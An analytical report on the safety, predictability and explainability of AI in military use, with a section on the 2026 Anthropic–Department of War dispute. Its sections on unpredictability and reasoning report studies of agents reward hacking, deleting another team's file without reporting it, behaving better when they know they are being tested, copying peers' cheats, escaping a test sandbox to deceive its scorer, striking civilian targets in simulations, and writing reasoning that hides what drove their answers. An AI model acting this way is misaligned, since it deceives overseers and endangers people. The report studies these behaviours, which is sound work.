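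The ministry does not fully keep to its own claim. In 2022 it rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement. The directive commits it to using AI for "demonstrably beneficial" purposes and gives special attention to AI in physical attacks. Officials could reply that the absence of a human is part of how a weapon attacks. That reply makes the claim's wording defensible but removes most of its content, since people can redescribe almost any forbidden task as a forbidden way of doing something else.

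Blanchard and colleagues come close to the ministry's view because they would judge specific weapons in specific settings, though they would allow an outright ban where the risk is intolerable. The campaigners reject the ministry's view because they think a machine should never choose whom to kill, whatever the safeguards. The Red Cross proposal on unpredictable weapons is compatible with the ministry's view, since the proposed ban would depend on how well people can foresee and explain a weapon's effects. The disagreement is about whether some tasks are wrong in themselves for a machine or a government to perform, which test data cannot settle.

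### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) involved both safety and ethical arguments. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, traces the dispute to discussions in autumn 2025 about putting Anthropic's language model, Claude, on the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

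Anthropic's case on weapons was mostly about reliability. The day before the orders, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the department improve them. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. That could mean that the models are not yet good enough, or that humans ought to make those judgements.

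Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He called it incompatible with democratic values, and said that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also objected on reliability grounds, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Making Claude perfectly reliable would resolve only this second objection.

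The department argued mainly about authority. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who likewise argued in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This objection, too, would apply even if the model worked perfectly. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, according to an account the department did not dispute in court, said nothing about the model being unsafe.

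Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made safety and security arguments in a memorandum dated three days after Hegseth's order. He warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, that its performance could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable or alter it during a war. The district court found these fears unsupported. Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

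Another of the department's complaints is partly about principle and partly about reliability. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to a limit. A tool that needs its supplier's consent in mid-operation is less dependable, even if the model never errs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) likewise criticised the court for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, which it had no technical means to enforce.

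Better engineering could have settled only part of this dispute. If the model were perfect, most of Anthropic's published objections to autonomous weapons would no longer apply, but it would still object to surveillance, and the department would still insist on every lawful use. The two sides may have differed less in practice than their argument suggested. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reported that the department denied intending to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, and that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". For instance, they might disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous if an officer approves forty targets with one click.

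The courts have divided over the department's response. In August the district court ruled largely for Anthropic and called the measures unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Morse (2026) notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the vote was 2–1. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

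### Whether to keep safety and ethics apart

Separating safety risks from ethical concerns makes it clearer who has to do what. Engineers can measure how often a model mislabels vans, and a safety official can refuse a system that does it too often, but neither can measure dignity. When one assessment covers both, a good reliability score can make a system look ethical even though nobody has asked whether the army should be doing the job at all. People who object on principle also weaken their case if they argue only about reliability, because the next model may be reliable.

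Separating safety from ethics can also keep people out of decisions where they would be useful. The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel advised on the ministry's five principles, but when the 2022 statement came out, the panel had played no part in policy on AI safety or lethal autonomous weapons.

The main argument for treating safety risks and ethical concerns together is that nobody can set a safety threshold without making a value judgement. The British defence standard on safety management defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", and test results cannot establish what is intolerable. Blanchard and colleagues offer a preliminary, illustrative grid for rating risks. In it, "serious" harm, the second-highest of five levels, counts as a "negligible" risk whenever its likelihood is below 20 per cent, a rating that few people living near a weapon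 would accept. The researchers suggest adjusting the likelihoods for the quality of the evidence, but someone still has to decide where each boundary goes.

Blanchard and colleagues also borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to make such judgements visible. In simplified notation it is (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*), where *I* is how badly a weapon interferes with a principle such as sparing civilians, *C* is how much the weapon would help a competing interest such as national security, and *a* and *b* are the weights a community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. Suppose *I* and *C* are both 2. A community that sets *a* at 4 and *b* at 2 gets a result of 2, while one that reverses the weights gets 0.5. The two communities disagree about the weapon even though they accept the same evidence about its effects. Blanchard and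 colleagues decline to assign real numbers, and want military, civilian and humanitarian groups to decide together how much risk is tolerable. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when a weapon crosses borders.

A threshold that looks neutral can hide the same choice. The British directive suggests that a new system might need to perform at least as well overall as what it replaces. If analysts working alone mislabel 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, a model that mislabels 4 per cent passes, even if most of its errors are in a region where the analysts rarely made mistakes. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection from Australia's army that treats these concerns together, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask who should bear the consequences of accepting more risk, and observe that in war it is too often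 the innocent.

It seems best to separate the measurements from the judgements but have the same people review both before they approve a system. For the surveillance drone, testers would report the error rate for each region and type of terrain without deciding whether it was good enough. An official who answers to ministers would set the acceptable limit, explain it in public as far as secrecy allows, and decide whether the army should be watching those roads at all.

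## Unpredictability

An AI system is unpredictable when its developers or users cannot foresee what it will do in a given situation. An army that buys the fictional surveillance drone, for example, needs to know what it will do over a particular road on a particular morning. Unpredictability has at least four causes. A system may give different outputs for the same input, fail in conditions that its training data lacked, satisfy the objective its developers wrote down but not the one they had in mind, or work well alone but badly alongside other systems. Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model by changing one setting, but they cannot make a model trained on desert photographs work over snow this way.

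### Unreliable or unforeseeable

Suppose there are two versions of the drone's model. Version A mislabels the 10 per cent of civilian vehicles that have a roof rack and gets the rest right. Version B mislabels only 2 per cent, but nobody has found any pattern in its errors.

Version A is less reliable because it makes five times as many mistakes as version B. But an analyst who knows about the roof racks can ignore its labels on vehicles that have them, look at the pictures and get nearly everything right. An analyst using version B has to check every vehicle or pass on two errors in every hundred vehicles. If the reports may lead to air strikes, version A is arguably safer.

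*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar point with six driving systems that all perform validly 62.5 per cent of the time on average, but differ in how well a user can predict their failures. It argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. That priority must have a limit, because a drone that labelled every vehicle "civilian" would be perfectly predictable but useless.

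### The predictability problem

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of unpredictability in national security, calls the issue the "predictability problem". It defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. It treats an output as unpredictable if no one could have foreseen it when the system went into use, even if the output follows logically from how the system works.

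They argue that nobody can account for every source of error, because designing, building and deploying a system takes so many steps. They add that even a system without errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. They therefore want governments to regulate the team of people and machines rather than the machine alone, and to adapt the British safety law principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

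Blanchard, Taddeo and colleagues later qualified this account. They observe that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, so its unpredictability has bounds. The surveillance drone may unexpectedly mislabel a van, but it cannot bomb the van because it carries no weapons. Armies can therefore reduce risk cheaply by leaving out capabilities a system does not need. This protection is weaker, though, when the system's output goes to people who have weapons.

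They also point out that mathematicians have known of formal limits on prediction since the 1950s. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This limit matters less for the drone because its model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each image, so anyone can find out what it will do with a photograph by running it. But the army cannot run the model in advance on photographs that have not yet been taken.

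A further objection to Taddeo and colleagues' definition is that it covers welcome surprises as well as dangerous ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that original, unpredictable outputs are one reason people use AI. For example, a staff officer who asks a language model for ten ways an enemy might attack a bridge hopes to see some they had not considered. The definition is therefore probably too broad for a safety official, who mainly needs to foresee when a system will do something harmful.

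### Variation between runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each token at random. The probability of token *i* is usually *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the model's score for that token and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise the drone's sightings, and the summary so far ends with "The convoy was probably". If the only plausible next words are "military", with a score of 2, and "civilian", with a score of 0, then at a temperature of 1 the software picks "military" 88 per cent of the time, so about one run in eight contradicts the others. The difference can then grow, because the chosen word becomes part of the text the model uses to compute scores for later words. A summary that calls the convoy civilian may then leave it out of the list of threats.

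At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "military" rises to 98 per cent, and at temperatures close to zero the software picks it practically every time. This makes the output repeatable, apart from small rounding differences between computers, but doesn't make it correct, so if the convoy was civilian, the summary will be wrong on every run.

The drone's own image model makes no random choices, so it always gives the same image the same label. Its output can still look random to the analyst, because consecutive video frames differ slightly in shadow and sensor noise, and the label of a van whose score is near the threshold may flip from "civilian" to "military" and back.

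The best recent measurement of inconsistency tested civilian models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

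The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100 per cent on a measure that allows failed tries. But their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with the best at 92.4 per cent, when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and across the variations.

The strict measure reflects both randomness and sensitivity to small changes in a question, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the whole gap. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because at least one of five earlier models had to get each original wrong at least once in four tries. The more worrying result for armies may be that visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

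### Brittleness

Distribution shift exposes a model's brittleness, which comes from how it is trained. Training lowers the average penalty on the drone's 80,000 photographs but doesn't directly constrain what the model does with any other image. Many parameter settings give almost the same low penalty on those photographs but produce different outputs on others. One setting might rely on the shape of the vehicle, while another might rely partly on whether there is a road under it, because most of the civilian photographs came from public roads.

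Suppose two image classifiers learn to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and one of them relies on whether the vehicle is on a road. Both would do well on test photographs from the same collection as their training photographs. But if snow blocked the roads and farmers drove across their fields, the model that relies on roads would label their vans "military". Its confidence scores might stay high, because nobody trained it to give low scores to unfamiliar scenes.

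The overall error rate can also change when the model does not, because it is an average of the error rates in different conditions, weighted by the share of vehicles that the drone films in each. If the model mislabels 2 per cent of civilian vehicles over dry ground and 10 per cent over snow, it mislabels 2.4 per cent overall in an autumn when the drone films 5 per cent of the vehicles over snow. In a winter when that share is 80 per cent, it mislabels 8.4 per cent. An army that has measured both rates can forecast this increase, but it cannot forecast the effect of a condition missing from its test images.

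Developers can retrain the model on pictures of snow, but this risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that has processed new data can no longer classify the old (Geneva Centre for Security Policy [GCSP], 2022). The drone might learn to recognise vans in snow but get worse at recognising them in the desert, so engineers usually mix old photographs with the new ones and then repeat the original tests. Grounding the drone when it snows is cheaper than retraining, as long as somebody notices that the conditions have changed. An enemy's search for inputs that cause failures is treated as tampering rather than unpredictability.

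### The stated objective and the intended one

Developers have to express what they want as a formula or an automatic check, and this usually leaves something out. Training, or any other search for a high score, then favours whatever scores best, even if it is behaviour the developers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

The obvious way to stop the system in Puscas's example from circling over one lorry is to count each vehicle only once, but this may lead to a different problem. Suppose the army adds a route planner to the surveillance drone and gives the planner one point for each different vehicle that the model labels "military". One route passes six army lorries and almost nothing else, so it earns six points. Another passes 500 civilian vans in a market town. The model mislabels 2 per cent of them as military, so this route earns ten points and the planner sends the drone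 to the town.

The planner maximises its points as specified, and the model has its usual error rate. But the score counts false alarms as well as true sightings, so the planner steers the drone towards the places where the model makes the most mistakes. The army could award points only for sightings that a ground patrol confirms, but the planner would then send the drone more often to roads near patrols.

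Researchers say an AI system is reward hacking, or cheating, when it passes a check without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

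OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent. Small differences mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

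An AI agent that rarely misbehaves in tests may do so more often in real work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by the pseudonymous peralice (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a sentence to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds more widely, an army could not assume that an agent which behaved well in trials would behave the same way on operations.

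There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident, so they cannot be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

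### Effects that appear only between systems

Two systems can each pass their tests and still go wrong together. For example, an army might fly two surveillance drones over the same district, each of which labels a vehicle "military" if it scores at least 0.8. To avoid missing tanks, engineers lower the threshold to 0.5 for any vehicle that the other drone has already reported. If one drone then mislabels a civilian vehicle, the other is more likely to make the same mistake.

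One drone films a dusty van in poor light and wrongly labels it "military", with a score of 0.82. The other drone scores the same van 0.55. Flying alone, it would have labelled the van "civilian", but because of the first drone's label, it also labels the van "military". The analyst sees two matching labels and takes this as confirmation, although the second depended on the first. Testing each drone separately would not reveal the problem.

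Language-model agents also influence each other in less obvious ways, such as by copying each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted". Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

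In some of these experiments Vaid changed only the label, so the label must have caused the difference between "accepted" and "rejected". The exposure also had a lasting effect. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The 32 per cent rate suggests the tasks were already tempting, so absolute rates may be much lower elsewhere.

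In July 2026, a similar incident occurred outside such experiments when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### How errors compound

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *r* and failures are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *r*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a 100-step task about 37 per cent. For the 100-step task to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 950 attempts.

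Errors are often not independent. Suppose the 100 steps are 100 vehicles that the drone labels on one flight. If fog makes every label wrong on one flight in 100 and there are no other errors, 99 per cent of labels are right and 99 per cent of flights have no errors. If every flight instead has exactly one wrong label, 99 per cent of labels are still right, but no flight is free of errors. An accuracy of 99 per cent per step is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent for the whole task.

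Agents' errors tend to cluster, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads at every later step. This clustering and agents' ability to repair some mistakes can both make the simple formula too pessimistic.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters when engineers add backup models. If three models each mislabel 2 per cent of vans and the majority decides, independent errors bring the combined error rate down to about 0.12 per cent. The rate stays near 2 per cent if all three models learned from the same photographs and fail on the same vans.

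Buying models from different companies may not solve this. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. The study measures how closely models match human judgements rather than how often they are right, so it is only indirect evidence about vans.

### Simulated military crises

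*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how three language models (GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model) behave when they play governments in simulated nuclear crises. It recorded their moves on a scale where 450 marks the threshold of tactical nuclear use, 725 an expanded nuclear campaign and 1,000 strategic nuclear war.

The Claude model was consistent, with a median of about 850 in both versions of the game, and never reached 1,000, the score for strategic nuclear war. The Gemini model varied much more. The middle half of its results spanned 338 points, more than the distance from an expanded nuclear campaign to strategic nuclear war, and it was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because the simulation randomly added accidents to its choices of 950 and 725. Claude was therefore easier to predict than Gemini, but it still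 consistently escalated to a high level.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how AI models choose targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all selected civilian targets, in breach of the laws of war. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Average simulated civilian casualties also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

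Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and the size of the differences between models supports this. The implications for a real headquarters are less clear, because these were general-purpose models that had not been adapted for military work, and they may have treated the crisis as a game. GPT-5.2, the newest model known to have been used in either study, is also well behind the models of late 2026. An army that uses GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 for planning would need to run its own simulations, ideally repeating the same scenario many times, to see how much the model's choices vary.

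### Are soldiers any more predictable?

A common reply to these concerns is that human soldiers are unpredictable too. In some respects, people are less consistent than models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared the two on survey questions that had several equivalent wordings. People's answers agreed across the wordings about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for one model and 100 per cent for the other eight.

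This seems to conflict with the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, but the tasks are different. A model can give the same opinion every time, whereas it has to count the mugs in the picture. Some models are also more sensitive than people to irrelevant details. Reversing the order of the options in a question about politics lowered the share of people choosing a particular answer by 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by 10.6 points for a model from the French company Mistral, but barely changed for three other models.

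Commanders need to be able to anticipate a system's failures, as well as rely on its consistency. Officers know from long experience that people do worse work when they are tired, frightened or new to the terrain. They can also usually expect someone who succeeds at a hard task to succeed at an easy one. Kelly and colleagues point out that this inference does not hold for models, which can do advanced mathematics and still fail at simple counting.

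Soldiers' mistakes are also more independent of one another. If 100 sentries each misjudge 2 per cent of vans, typically about two of them will misjudge a given van. If 100 drones run the same model with the same error rate, all of them may misjudge the same van. The average number of errors is the same, but the sentries produce a few false reports regularly, while the drones may produce none for weeks and then a hundred in one morning. Soldiers can also err together, after a bad order or a rumour, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large, and commanders who plan around the average would be unprepared for so many errors at once.

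### Are more capable models more predictable?

More capable models seem to be more consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and the leading models were near the bottom of that range. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. A developer's training methods probably matter too, since the seven lowest cheating rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

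But the failures that remain may be harder to foresee or even notice. NIST warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat on tests. In runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. When peralice first read these runs, the grader seemed to be at fault, and the mismatch became clear only on closer inspection.

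People also give longer tasks to more capable models. If a new model fails on one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but users give it tasks of 1,000 steps instead of 100, it will still complete only about 37 per cent of them, assuming errors are independent.

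## Unexplainability

An AI system is unexplainable when nobody can say, in terms a person can use, why it produced a particular output. This differs from unpredictability. An analyst who knows that a surveillance drone's model mislabels vans with roof racks can predict its mistakes without knowing why roof racks cause them. Engineers can also sometimes work out after an accident why a model failed in a way that nobody predicted.

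### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of training and complexity. Any of them could prevent the drone's analyst from learning why the model labelled a van "military". The supplier may know the reason but refuse to share it. The supplier may have published a full description that the analyst never learned to read. Or nobody may know, because the label comes from arithmetic on millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a reason a person would give.

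Only complexity is an intrinsic risk, because it would remain even if the supplier were open and the analyst well trained. Armies can reduce secrecy through contracts, which Browne and Bailey want to secure data rights so that the military can inspect and update its models. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could design better camouflage. Where security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, the UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff to find other ways of understanding the system well enough.

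The phrase "black box" can mean that a developer will not explain a model or that nobody can. The Pentagon's Emil Michael could have meant either when he used it of Claude in 2026. Full access to a model is not enough to explain it. Anthropic has that access to its own models, but it says on its research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

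### Who needs to know what

Transparency means that people can get information about a system, such as its training data, its test results and whether it contains a learned model. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is an account, intended for a particular person, of why the system produced a particular output. These concepts are distinct, although researchers use the terms inconsistently. A supplier who published every parameter of the drone's model would make it more transparent but hardly more interpretable. A supplier could also attach an explanation to every label without making the model interpretable, and the explanations might be wrong.

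The UK Ministry of Defence requires its project teams to identify each group that deals with a system and how much that group needs to understand. The drone's developers need to know which features of a photograph the model relies on so that they can correct the training data, and they have weeks to find out. The analyst has a few seconds per vehicle to decide whether to trust its label. A highlighted gun barrel would help, because the analyst can check it against the picture.

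A commander needs to know where and when the model tends to fail, but rarely why it assigned a particular label. Before anyone uses a weapon, a military lawyer has to judge whether it can distinguish lawful targets from other people and objects in the planned conditions. After an attack, the lawyer asks what the commander knew and could have found out.

An accident investigator needs the original image, the exact version of the model, and records of what the screen displayed and what the analyst did next. With the image and the model, the investigator can paint out the roof rack, run the model again and see whether the label changes. If the army has retrained the model without keeping a copy of the old version, the investigator cannot run this test.

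### Readable models and input scores

The most direct remedy is to use a model simple enough for people to read. Engineers could give the drone a points system, with three points for tracks, three for a gun barrel and one for green paint, and have it label anything with four or more points "military". Anyone could then see that a green excavator on tracks gets the wrong label because its tracks and paint add up to four points.

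However, a camera supplies only brightness values, so the drone would still need another model, probably a neural network, to find the tracks and barrels. Readable models work better on tables of facts, such as aircraft maintenance records. Readable models can also mislead, because people supply their own reasons for a rule. A reader might assume that green paint earns a point because armies paint vehicles green, when it earns one because of how the photographers chose their pictures.

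Where only a neural network will do, engineers can score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The score for part *i* is

φᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of parts already uncovered, *v* is the model's output when it receives only those parts, and the average runs over every order in which the software could uncover the parts.

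Suppose the drone's model gives a photograph of a lorry on sand a "military" score of 0.9. Engineers divide the picture into the lorry and the background. When they cover both with grey patches, the score is 0.5. With only the lorry visible it is 0.6, and with only the background visible it is 0.7. Uncovering the lorry adds 0.1 if they uncover it first and 0.2 if they uncover it second, an average of 0.15. Uncovering the background adds 0.2 if they uncover it first and 0.3 if they uncover it second, an average of 0.25. The model relies more on the sand than on the lorry, which should worry its developers.

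But the result depends on how the engineers hide parts of the photograph. If they blur those parts instead of painting them grey, the lorry alone might score 0.8. With the other scores unchanged, the lorry's contribution would rise to 0.25 and the background's would fall to 0.15, although the photograph and the model are the same.

Heat maps, which colour the pixels that seem to matter most, can also mislead. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some popular kinds barely change when researchers replace a model's trained parameters with random ones. These maps mostly trace the outlines in a picture, so a highlighted gun barrel may be no evidence that the model uses it.

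### Studying a model's internal activity

Researchers can also study activations, the numbers that a model's units pass to one another while it processes an input. They look for units, or combinations of units, that respond to something recognisable, such as a wheel or a road. Part of the drone's model might respond to roads without affecting the label, so researchers have to alter its activations and check whether the label changes.

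Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model converts an activation into text, and a second copy estimates the original activation from the text alone. Anthropic trains the two copies together so that the estimate matches the original as closely as possible.

Anthropic tested the new method by giving a model a hidden motive and asking auditors to discover it. Auditors who used the method succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data that had implanted the motive. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method is an improvement, but auditors who used it still failed in most attempts.

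The sentences can also be false. One wrongly described the model's input as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that error by reading the input, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods. An accident investigator could use such text as a lead, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

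Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how its models work. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

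Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the apparent disorder came from weak tools and flaws in early models. In the last layer of one well-known image model, almost no units seemed to have a clear function. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that individual units are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

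Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, developers and investigators would benefit most. The drone's analyst would benefit less, because a label may depend on thousands of units acting together, and someone would still have only a few seconds to pick out the ones that matter.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest kind of explanation to read. If an agent that plans patrols writes that it chose the northern road because the southern one was flooded, an officer can check the flood report. But the text is another output of the model, not a record of its calculation, and it can omit whatever determined the answer.

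Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent choosing a route might similarly favour the northern road because it came first in a list, but cite flooding on the other roads as its reason.

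Those models are now old, but newer ones can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, described in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also indicate that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI systems are doing.

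### Do explanations improve decisions?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its research teams tried to build models that people could understand and that were still nearly as accurate, then tested the explanations on users. Some teams worked on tools for analysts who sift images and other data, and others on autonomous systems. The programme's managers concluded in 2021 that users preferred systems that came with explanations. But they found that explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

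*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people given a model's prediction with an explanation were no more accurate than people given the prediction alone. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) has since tested explanations written by a language model. The researchers, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, recruited 320 people online for civilian tasks. Participants used a table of facts about a person to judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation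 that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only its predictions. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. About 30 per cent of people without explanations were more accurate than the model, compared with 23 per cent of people who saw persuasive explanations, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Trained analysts might behave differently, but an army should not assume that adding explanations to a display will make its analysts more careful.

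*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) also found that predictions alone helped people as much as predictions with explanations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people using a system that set out evidence for and against each option did no better than people with no AI.

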